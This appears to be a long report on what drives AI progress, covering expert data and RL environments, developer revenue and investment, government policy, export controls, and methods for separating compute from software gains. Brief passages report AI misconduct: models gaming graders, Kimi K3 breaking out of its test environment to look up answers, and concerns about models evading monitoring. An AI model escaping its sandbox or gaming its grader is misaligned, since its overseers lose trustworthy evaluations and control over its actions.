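Some skills appear too rarely on the web for a model to learn them well, so developers pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write problems, worked answers and grading criteria. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, one of the companies that organise this work, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that its competitor Scale AI was probably of similar size. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments.

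An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, software in which the model can act and an automatic grader. It might contain a copy of a shopping website, with instructions to return an order and a program that checks whether the return went through. The model's attempts become its training data. A model that tries each of 10,000 tasks 64 times, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt, produces 12.8 billion tokens. Extra attempts require only more compute, but new tasks and reliable graders take skilled work.

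The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as the older K3 with much more post-training, covering hundreds of subject areas. K3.1 Pro's hacking score more than doubled even after the data removal, while its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose only from 56% to 61%. Moonshot also built a shared system to check the quality of its environments. Graders need checking because models can find ways to score well without doing the work. In one evaluation, K3 broke out of its test environment and looked up the answers online.

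### How much "algorithmic" progress is really data progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that much of the recent progress forecasters call algorithmic was progress in data. Developers replaced loosely filtered web pages with text chosen or written to teach the skills they wanted, while the basic design of their models changed little. Epoch AI calls his argument the best case it knows for the view that better data explains most software progress.

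Millidge compares two open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3, which is far more capable despite having nearly the same design. But Qwen3 also trained on more tokens, which takes more compute, so not all of the improvement comes from better data. Millidge also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which performed well for their size after training on synthetic text, but their results don't account for the compute used to produce that text. The revenue of data companies shows that developers believe good data is worth buying, but it doesn't measure how much the data improves their models.

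Gundlach and colleagues use a much lower estimate from earlier research, that data selection gives at most a 3-fold gain. In the main study they cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, although that study's researchers claimed a factor of 10 for their own new dataset. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3 is 11% of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, and a factor of 10 is 23%.

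The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The factor of 3 covers the selection of web text for pretraining up to 2023. Millidge's argument is mainly about later models and includes synthetic data, expert examples and RL environments. The two positions also use different measures. Data that improve a model's mathematics may barely reduce its loss on ordinary web text but can greatly raise its benchmark scores. Some of that increase may come from training on problems that resemble the tests.

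The 22,000-fold estimate combines the effects of better data and of algorithms that make better use of the same data, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish the two.

Epoch AI finds Millidge's explanation plausible for the most recent progress, since models have improved without much growth in training compute. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast software progress, which distillation and synthetic data cannot explain.

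Distillation weakens both the algorithmic and the data explanations of progress. An analyst who counts only a student model's training compute may credit its improvement to algorithms, and one who notices that it learned from better examples may credit data, but part of the improvement comes from the compute that trained the teacher. Better data probably explains a large share of the recent gains in small models and in models that follow the frontier, but its share at the frontier is much less certain. A fair test would train old and new designs on both old and new datasets with equal compute, and would count the compute used to create the data.

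## How revenue and investment pay for AI development

Commercial AI development runs in a loop. A more capable model earns revenue, and both that revenue and the revenue investors expect later attract capital, which the developer spends on chips, staff and data to build the next model. Higher spending explains most of the recent growth in frontier training compute, so this loop largely determines how fast that compute can grow. Outsiders could check developers' figures much better in 2026, when OpenAI's audited accounts leaked and Anthropic published its finances before its initial public offering (IPO) of shares.

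### From a better model to revenue

Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

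Fast-growing companies often quote a "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic calculates its run rate from the last 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate for spring 2026, and TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) gives the autumn figures.

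| 2026 | Anthropic's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| February | $14 billion |
| March | $19 billion |
| April | $30 billion |
| May | over $47 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion |

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes much of this growth to business demand for Claude's programming skills and, more recently, to Mythos, which found more than 10,000 previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems.

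Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though summer may also be a slow season. If that is right, revenue depends on how a model compares with its rivals as well as on how capable it is.

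### Capital raised on expected revenue

Investors fund AI companies in the expectation of future revenue. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO on 19 November 2026, the largest in history. Its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or about 25 times its run-rate revenue. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier that year at a valuation of $852 billion.

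Suppliers provide capital too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses other companies' filings to describe several such arrangements. Amazon, which sells computing to Anthropic, invested $8.0 billion in it between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares. A separate company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which builds those chips with Google, guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Anthropic gets the chips long before it could pay for them outright, and Broadcom may have to repay lenders if Anthropic stops paying rent.

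### What the money buys

Computing and infrastructure were Anthropic's largest operating cost in the first half of 2026, at $8.95 billion, or 53% of the roughly $17 billion it spent, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The company also spent $3.15 billion on staff and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships.

OpenAI spent $34.0 billion in 2025, including $19.2 billion on research and development, according to leaked accounts reported in *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). Research and development alone cost almost one and a half times the company's revenue. OpenAI paid $10.6 billion of its research and development budget to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power.

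A single training run takes only part of such budgets. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $350 million by the estimate given earlier. Using every chip at Colossus 2 for 90 days would cost about $6.5 billion at $2 per H100-equivalent hour, although no developer is known to have trained a model on that scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than 20 times what it spent in the whole of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) calculates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly, about threefold a year.

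AI developers rent much of their computing capacity, so cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay for many of the buildings and chips in advance. The industry's capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year.

### How long compute can quadruple every year

A hypothetical developer starts with Anthropic's annualized third-quarter figures of $68 billion in revenue and $40 billion in compute spending. Each year, its revenue doubles and its compute use quadruples. The table shows its compute bill at constant prices and then with performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025. All figures are in billions of dollars.

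| Year | Revenue | Compute bill at constant prices | Compute bill with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 136 | 160 | 107 |
| 2 | 272 | 640 | 288 |
| 3 | 544 | 2,560 | 774 |

At constant prices, compute costs $24 billion more than the developer earns in year 1 and $368 billion more in year 2. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale brought the total to about $228 billion. That would cover the shortfall in year 1 but not in year 2. With cheaper chips, the shortfall is $16 billion in year 2 and $230 billion in year 3, so the money would last almost to the end of year 3. The table leaves out salaries and other costs, which would use up the money sooner.

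A developer could borrow more, but only while lenders expect later revenue to repay them. It could also hope that chips improve faster, although buyers do not always benefit immediately. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing capacity at short notice in the third quarter and says this cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

Otherwise, the growth of compute must slow. A developer that keeps spending the same share of its revenue on compute can expand it each year by the growth in revenue times the improvement in performance per dollar. In this example, revenue doubles and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, so compute grows about 3-fold a year instead of 4-fold. After four years, the developer would have less than a third of the compute it would have had by quadrupling every year.

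By the same arithmetic, quadrupling requires revenue to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Both leading developers are currently growing faster than that. Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% is equivalent to about 4.6-fold a year, and OpenAI's doubling between the end of 2025 and August 2026 is equivalent to about 3-fold. But $68 billion growing 2.7-fold a year would reach $3.5 trillion after four years, more than a tenth of current US economic output. Unless AI has taken over a very large amount of paid work by then, revenue growth will have fallen below the required rate.

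### Feedback from users

Selling a model also helps a developer improve the next one. The developer can see which answers users reject, where agents get stuck and what people use the model for, then turn common failures into training tasks. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If one in a thousand rated one answer each week, OpenAI would receive about 900,000 weekly ratings without paying anyone for them.

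The most useful user data may be the hardest to obtain, because companies that give AI agents long, specialised tasks often forbid developers to train on their data. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems that Anthropic had with Fable in 2026. Developers have published little about how much user feedback contributes, but their large spending on expert examples and RL environments suggests that user feedback does not meet their needs.

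### Competition and secrecy

A developer that falls behind can lose business within months, so it has a strong reason to release improvements as soon as they are ready. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although it released other models in between. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Many releases use the same pretrained model as the previous version, with more post-training, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at a steady rate.

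Competition also lowers prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Lower prices attract users but leave less money per user for research.

Developers protect their lead by publishing less, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. Secrecy makes the field less efficient because companies pay to discover the same things. If three developers each spend $1 billion to find the same improvement, $2 billion of that spending is duplicated. But a developer might not spend the first $1 billion if rivals could copy the result immediately. Ideas still spread when researchers change jobs, when developers of open models publish technical reports and when followers train their models on a leader's outputs.

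Patents show growing commercial interest in AI over a longer period. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the number of AI papers doubled about every ten years, while the number of patents since 2012 has grown about as fast as the benchmark measures in their paper, which double every two and a half to three years.

### From universities to companies

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, measured the shift of AI research from universities to industry. About 21% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, and nearly 70% did in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

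The cost of compute explains much of researchers' move from universities to companies. University researchers can still invent a method and test it in a small model, but some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only in large models. Researchers who move to a company can run those larger tests, but they usually lose the freedom to publish. The move probably speeds up work on products companies can sell, but it also leaves fewer people outside the companies to check their results or pursue ideas with no clear commercial use.

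### Debt and the sell-off of late 2026

The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). That equals about 30% of the industry's annual capital spending, so the companies still appear to pay for most of their construction from their own income. But leases and separate companies, like the one that owns Anthropic's chips, add to the debt.

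In late November the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was increasing risks to the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales and the customer's funding then depend on each other, so a problem at one company can spread to the other. The Bank also considered share prices high by some measures, even after they had fallen.

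Share prices had dropped sharply by then. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political obstacles to data centres. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, leaving it slightly below its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

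A fall in share prices makes a developer's next round of funding more expensive, though it doesn't reduce the cash the developer already has. So far the strongest companies can still raise money. Anthropic held its record IPO two weeks after the drop of 5 November. Its shares gained 17% on their first day, even as US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may be less willing to fund developers with slower growth.

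The more serious weakness is that developers have fixed costs and uncertain income. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic does not use. But 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges, which customers can reduce at any time.

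### The case that revenue justifies the spending

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence for the optimistic view. In the first half of 2025, the company spent $2 on computing for every dollar it earned, and a year later it spent 55 cents. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, partly because of the timing of payments. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%.

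Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On this view, the large commitments let the company replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper capacity that it already has the demand to fill.

Futurum Group warns that Anthropic's accounting for sales through cloud partners makes its revenue hard to compare with that of most software companies, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the run rate. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, so Anthropic's margins do not represent the industry. The accounts are strong evidence that demand is real and that Anthropic can afford its current spending, but much weaker evidence that it can afford commitments that run until 2045. Mowshowitz interprets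 the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. On this reading, the business plan depends on further acceleration.

### How quickly a funding cut would reach training compute

If investors stopped funding new projects, AI developers would first give up the computing they rent under short-term contracts. Such contracts accounted for about half of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026, and a developer could let them lapse within months. Another company could then rent the chips, probably at a lower price.

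After a cut in investment, long-term capacity would keep arriving for about two years, roughly the time needed to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. One of Anthropic's leases, for 401 megawatts in Kentucky, starts in stages across 2027 and 2028. Some projects would not survive, because owners short of money could abandon half-built sites and some contracts can be ended. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that 24% of the company's commitments, about $213.8 billion, are conditional or carry a right to terminate. The world's stock of AI chips would therefore probably keep growing through 2027, and the full effect of the cut would appear in 2028 or later.

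A funding cut could reduce the computing power used for training before it reduces the total. A developer short of cash would give priority to paying customers, and it can move chips from training to serving them almost immediately. If the cut came because demand had fallen, training could instead gain the chips no longer needed to serve users.

Douglas and Verstyuk found that the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when funding fell, do not stand out in their long-run measures of progress. But research then depended mostly on people, and computing became cheaper whether or not anyone funded AI. Their model gives computing an exponent of 0.2, based on its small share of costs in research organisations, so halving computing reduces research output by 13%. Payments to Microsoft made up 55% of OpenAI's research costs in 2025, and with an exponent of 0.55 to match that share, the same cut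 would reduce output by 32%.

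## How governments speed up and slow down AI development

Like investors, governments influence the direct drivers of AI progress by paying for research, chips and databases. They can also ban a company from selling a chip or releasing a model. Most of these policies take years to change what developers can train.

Some policies add to the world's total resources for AI, while others move resources between countries. A subsidy adds to the total if it produces an extra chip factory, but not if it only persuades a company to build a planned factory in Arizona instead of Taiwan. A country can therefore gain on its rivals without speeding up AI progress overall. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

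| Policy | Direct driver | Usual delay | Main effect on the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Algorithms | 5 to 20 years | Adds |
| Visas for researchers | Algorithms | Under a year | Mostly moves people |
| Public computing centres | Compute | 1 to 3 years | Mostly moves chips |
| Public databases | Data | 5 years to decades | Adds |
| Subsidies for chip factories | Compute | 3 to 5 years | Mostly moves production |
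| Faster power permits | Compute | 2 to 5 years | Adds |
| Export controls on chips | Compute | 1 to 3 years | Mostly moves chips |
| Legal limits on models | All three | Months after enforcement begins | Reduces, if widely adopted |

### Research grants and visas

In 2004, when few researchers worked on neural networks, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR began funding a programme on them, led by Geoffrey Hinton. Eight years later, Hinton's group in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that convinced many companies to invest in neural networks.

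The effects of funding cuts also take a long time to appear. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended most of its support for the field. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time, and again in the late 1980s after commercial systems built from hand-written rules had disappointed buyers. Douglas and Verstyuk found no visible slowdown in either period. This is only weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because a method that went undiscovered in 1975 because of them might not have mattered until the 1990s.

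Companies now do most frontier research, so a cut in government grants today would probably harm the supply of trained researchers more than it would harm current work on algorithms. Companies would notice the effect several years later.

Visa policy acts faster, but it mostly changes where researchers work. A move adds to overall AI progress when it gives the researcher access to much more computing power. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B skilled-worker visas. A frontier developer can easily pay that for a researcher it wants, but a university or small company often cannot. There is no good causal estimate of how visa policy changes the pace of AI progress.

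### Public computing and data

The EU's InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each (Wareham, 2026, *Making European Science Flourish in the AI Age*). Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, a gigafactory would have only a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2. The €20 billion is a little over 2% of what the industry spends on construction and equipment in a year.

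In June 2025 the EU had an estimated 4.8% of the world's GPU cluster performance, compared with 74.5% for the United States and 14.1% for China. European researchers can already apply for time at smaller public centres called AI factories, but Wareham reports that demand exceeds supply.

The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, links the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific datasets in one platform. It can have an effect sooner than a new data centre because the government already owns many of the machines and much of the data. Since 2022, China has steered new data centres towards western provinces with cheap electricity, and several of its cities give companies vouchers for computing time.

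While chips are scarce, a government that buys them mostly changes who gets them. That may still affect how they are used, since public researchers can train scientific models that no company would pay for. Nobody has a good estimate of how much public computing programmes have sped up AI. The groups that win computing time are usually stronger than those that don't, so comparing their results would exaggerate the benefit.

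Public data programmes are more likely to add to the total, because many researchers can use the same database at once. The EU has allocated about €1.2 billion to 177 research infrastructure projects since 2021. It is also creating the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that will pool data, computing and researchers. Much of the existing data needs work first. Wareham cites an estimate that only 30% to 40% of the EU's scientific datasets fully meet the standards for being easy to find, access, combine and reuse. Companies hold some of the best data, and badly designed sharing rules could discourage them from contributing it.

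### Chip factories and electricity

The US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. TSMC received an award of up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. It had announced the first of them in May 2020, two years before the law passed, and began volume production there in late 2024. The company may have expected a subsidy when it chose the site, so it is hard to tell how much of the factory it would have built without the law.

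An extra processor factory adds little to AI computing when something else needed to make AI chips is scarcer. In 2024, packaging and memory were scarce, so subsidies for packaging would have produced more AI chips than subsidies for processor factories.

Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best foreign chips, so a new factory in China may add more to their supply than a new factory in Arizona adds to US developers' supply. In 2024 the Chinese government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

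Decisions about electricity can affect the total computing power in operation more directly, because chips can't run without it. The world's stock of AI chips has been tripling each year, so if every new data centre opened a year late, the computing power in operation on any given date would be about a third of what it would have been without the delay. The actual reduction is smaller because delays affect only some sites, and developers can avoid part of the wait by generating power on site.

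Local opposition slows data center projects. By March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes. These figures overstate the lost capacity, since a developer that loses one site can apply for another. Opposition would slow the whole industry only if it spread to most places with enough electricity.

### Export controls on chips

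Export controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not another. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese developers can buy. Those developers can still read published research and train on public text, so the controls mainly affect their access to compute.

The first US rules banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which matched the H100's speed in AI arithmetic but had slower links between chips. The United States banned the H800 a year later. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a newer and better chip. Because the rules kept changing, their effect is hard to measure.

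The controls also work slowly, because buyers keep the chips they already have. Suppose two developers start with equal stocks, and one triples its stock every year while the other can buy nothing. The second has a third as many chips as the first after one year and a ninth after two. Chinese developers have slowed the growth of this gap with stockpiled chips, domestic ones and computing rented abroad, and smuggling also helps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

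### What DeepSeek-V3 shows

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Josephson notes that the final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, the runs would cost $5.6 million and $62 million respectively. V3 did at least as well as Llama on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported.

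The saving came from doing less arithmetic. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama. Applying C = 6ND to the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth of Llama's 4 × 10^25. V3 needed an eleventh of the chip-hours, so each chip did about the same arithmetic per hour in both runs.

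A better design can therefore replace many chips. But V3 is weaker evidence about export controls than the 11-fold difference suggests, partly because DeepSeek used chips that the first rules allowed. It could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and trained V3 on only 2,048 of them. V3 shows what a good team could do under weak controls, before several years of tighter ones had reduced its relative supply of chips.

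Part of the 11-fold difference also comes from Meta's choice of design for Llama. The model has a simple design that uses every parameter for every token, although mixture-of-experts models already existed and US developers could build them too.

The 2.79 million hours leave out experiments and failed runs. If the final run used 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's development compute, as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be 12 to 23 million hours. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could mean that even this total leaves out some compute.

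Josephson also points out that V3's most important improvements work best at large scale, so controls that limit a developer's experiments can slow algorithmic progress as well as restrict compute. Once DeepSeek has published a method, a rival with more compute may gain more from it. If the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a developer with ten times a rival's training compute gets 20 times the rival's effective compute when both use the method. Josephson concludes that controls will slow progress but probably won't stop it, because improvements that work at any scale will continue.

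### How far Chinese models are behind

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models range from about three to nine months. Epoch AI compares the best models from each country on its capabilities index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier on its own set of benchmarks. Other estimates cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best of these models are Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and computer security, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores.

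| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

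Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the gap. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two US models. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, matching it to the nearest US model above makes the gap too short, and matching it to the nearest one below makes the gap too long. Fitting a smooth line to each country's scores avoids this problem. The choice of method can matter a lot. For example, Epoch AI's average gap of 4 months for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index, which would take about 7 months at the usual frontier pace of 14 points a year.

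The AI gap between the US and China looks smaller in percentages. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. These figures shrink as benchmarks become too easy. A model that scores 95% is only 3 points behind one that scores 98%, but it fails two and a half times as often.

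The gap also depends on the task. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. It is unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that it could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

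A rough calculation shows that a shortage of compute could explain a gap of this size. The United States has about 5.3 times as much computing power as China, based on the cluster shares above. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and software becomes 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a 5.3-fold deficit equals about 7 months of growth. The close match with Epoch AI's average may be a coincidence, because the cluster data are incomplete and the calculation assumes that Chinese developers have equally good software and devote the same share of their chips to a single run.

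Even if a shortage of compute caused the gap between Chinese and US models, export controls would not explain all of it, because US companies also have much more money to spend on chips. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier baseline. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but there is no good estimate of how many months they have added. Their effect on total AI progress is smaller, since other buyers can use most of the chips that China does not get.

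### Laws on AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). At Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, the largest fine would be about $2 billion, or 5% of the company's yearly spending on compute. Losing European customers could cost much more. The powers are four months old, and it is too early to tell whether they have slowed any developer's training.

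Laws that use a compute threshold may also miss some frontier models. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had warned that rules based on pretraining scale would fit poorly once developers improved models through reasoning instead.

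In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's known AI cluster performance, so an enforced ban would at first sharply reduce the computing power available worldwide for advanced AI development. How long the reduction lasted would depend on how quickly chips, researchers and money could move abroad.

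### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting AI training according to the pretraining loss a model reaches. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published OpenAI's record of this loss and argued that developers should use it for shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Each developer would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until the developer was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then move to the next limit.

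A limit based on a model's loss covers better algorithms and data as well as compute, because all three lower the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who for this reason considers it much better than a compute limit. Mowshowitz also notes that losses are hard to compare between developers, though each developer could still use the measure to track its own models over time.

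Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published the losses of Anthropic's own models, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

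Second, developers could cheat with almost no downside by changing training so that a model's measured loss gets worse but its real ability does not. For example, a developer might move useful text from pretraining to a later stage. Outside inspectors could look for such changes, but they would need access to training details that companies keep secret.

The third objection is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

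A limit might also delay progress without preventing a later jump. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. If a developer's compute and software efficiency both tripled during a one-year wait, its next model could use nine times as much effective compute. The jump would be smaller if researchers needed large training runs to find the improvements.

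Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable, including compute for reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pretraining. Companies could still use their other compute for safety research and serving customers. The difficulty is deciding which work counts, since companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as something else. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than leave work that speeds up AI unrestricted.

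All these proposals depend on cooperation. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. It describes agreement among all frontier developers as hard to reach. If only US developers held back, the estimates above suggest that Chinese developers could catch up in three to nine months. They might take longer, because they would have no newer US models to learn from.

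## How much compute, algorithms and data have each contributed

A limit on training compute would slow AI a great deal if most progress has come from compute, and much less if it has come from better algorithms and data. Researchers have tried to measure these contributions by comparing models released at different dates. Some ask what made the best models better, while others ask how few resources a developer now needs to match an old model. Depending on the method, their results imply that compute supplied from about a quarter to 95% of the progress in language models.

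### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler method tracks the least training compute anyone has used to reach a fixed score. If the smallest successful run used 10^24 FLOP in January 2023 and 10^23 in January 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. This method requires few assumptions, but it uses only record-setting models, which may be unusual. Some were trained on the outputs of a larger model whose compute wasn't counted, and others may have been trained on problems similar to those in the test.

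The other method uses every model with a known score and fits a regression:

capability = a + b × log10(C) + d × t

C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The fitted number b is the gain from ten times as much compute, and d is the gain from releasing a model a year later with the same compute. Software progress per year is 10^(d/b). If tenfold compute adds 10 points and a year adds 5, software improves each year by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

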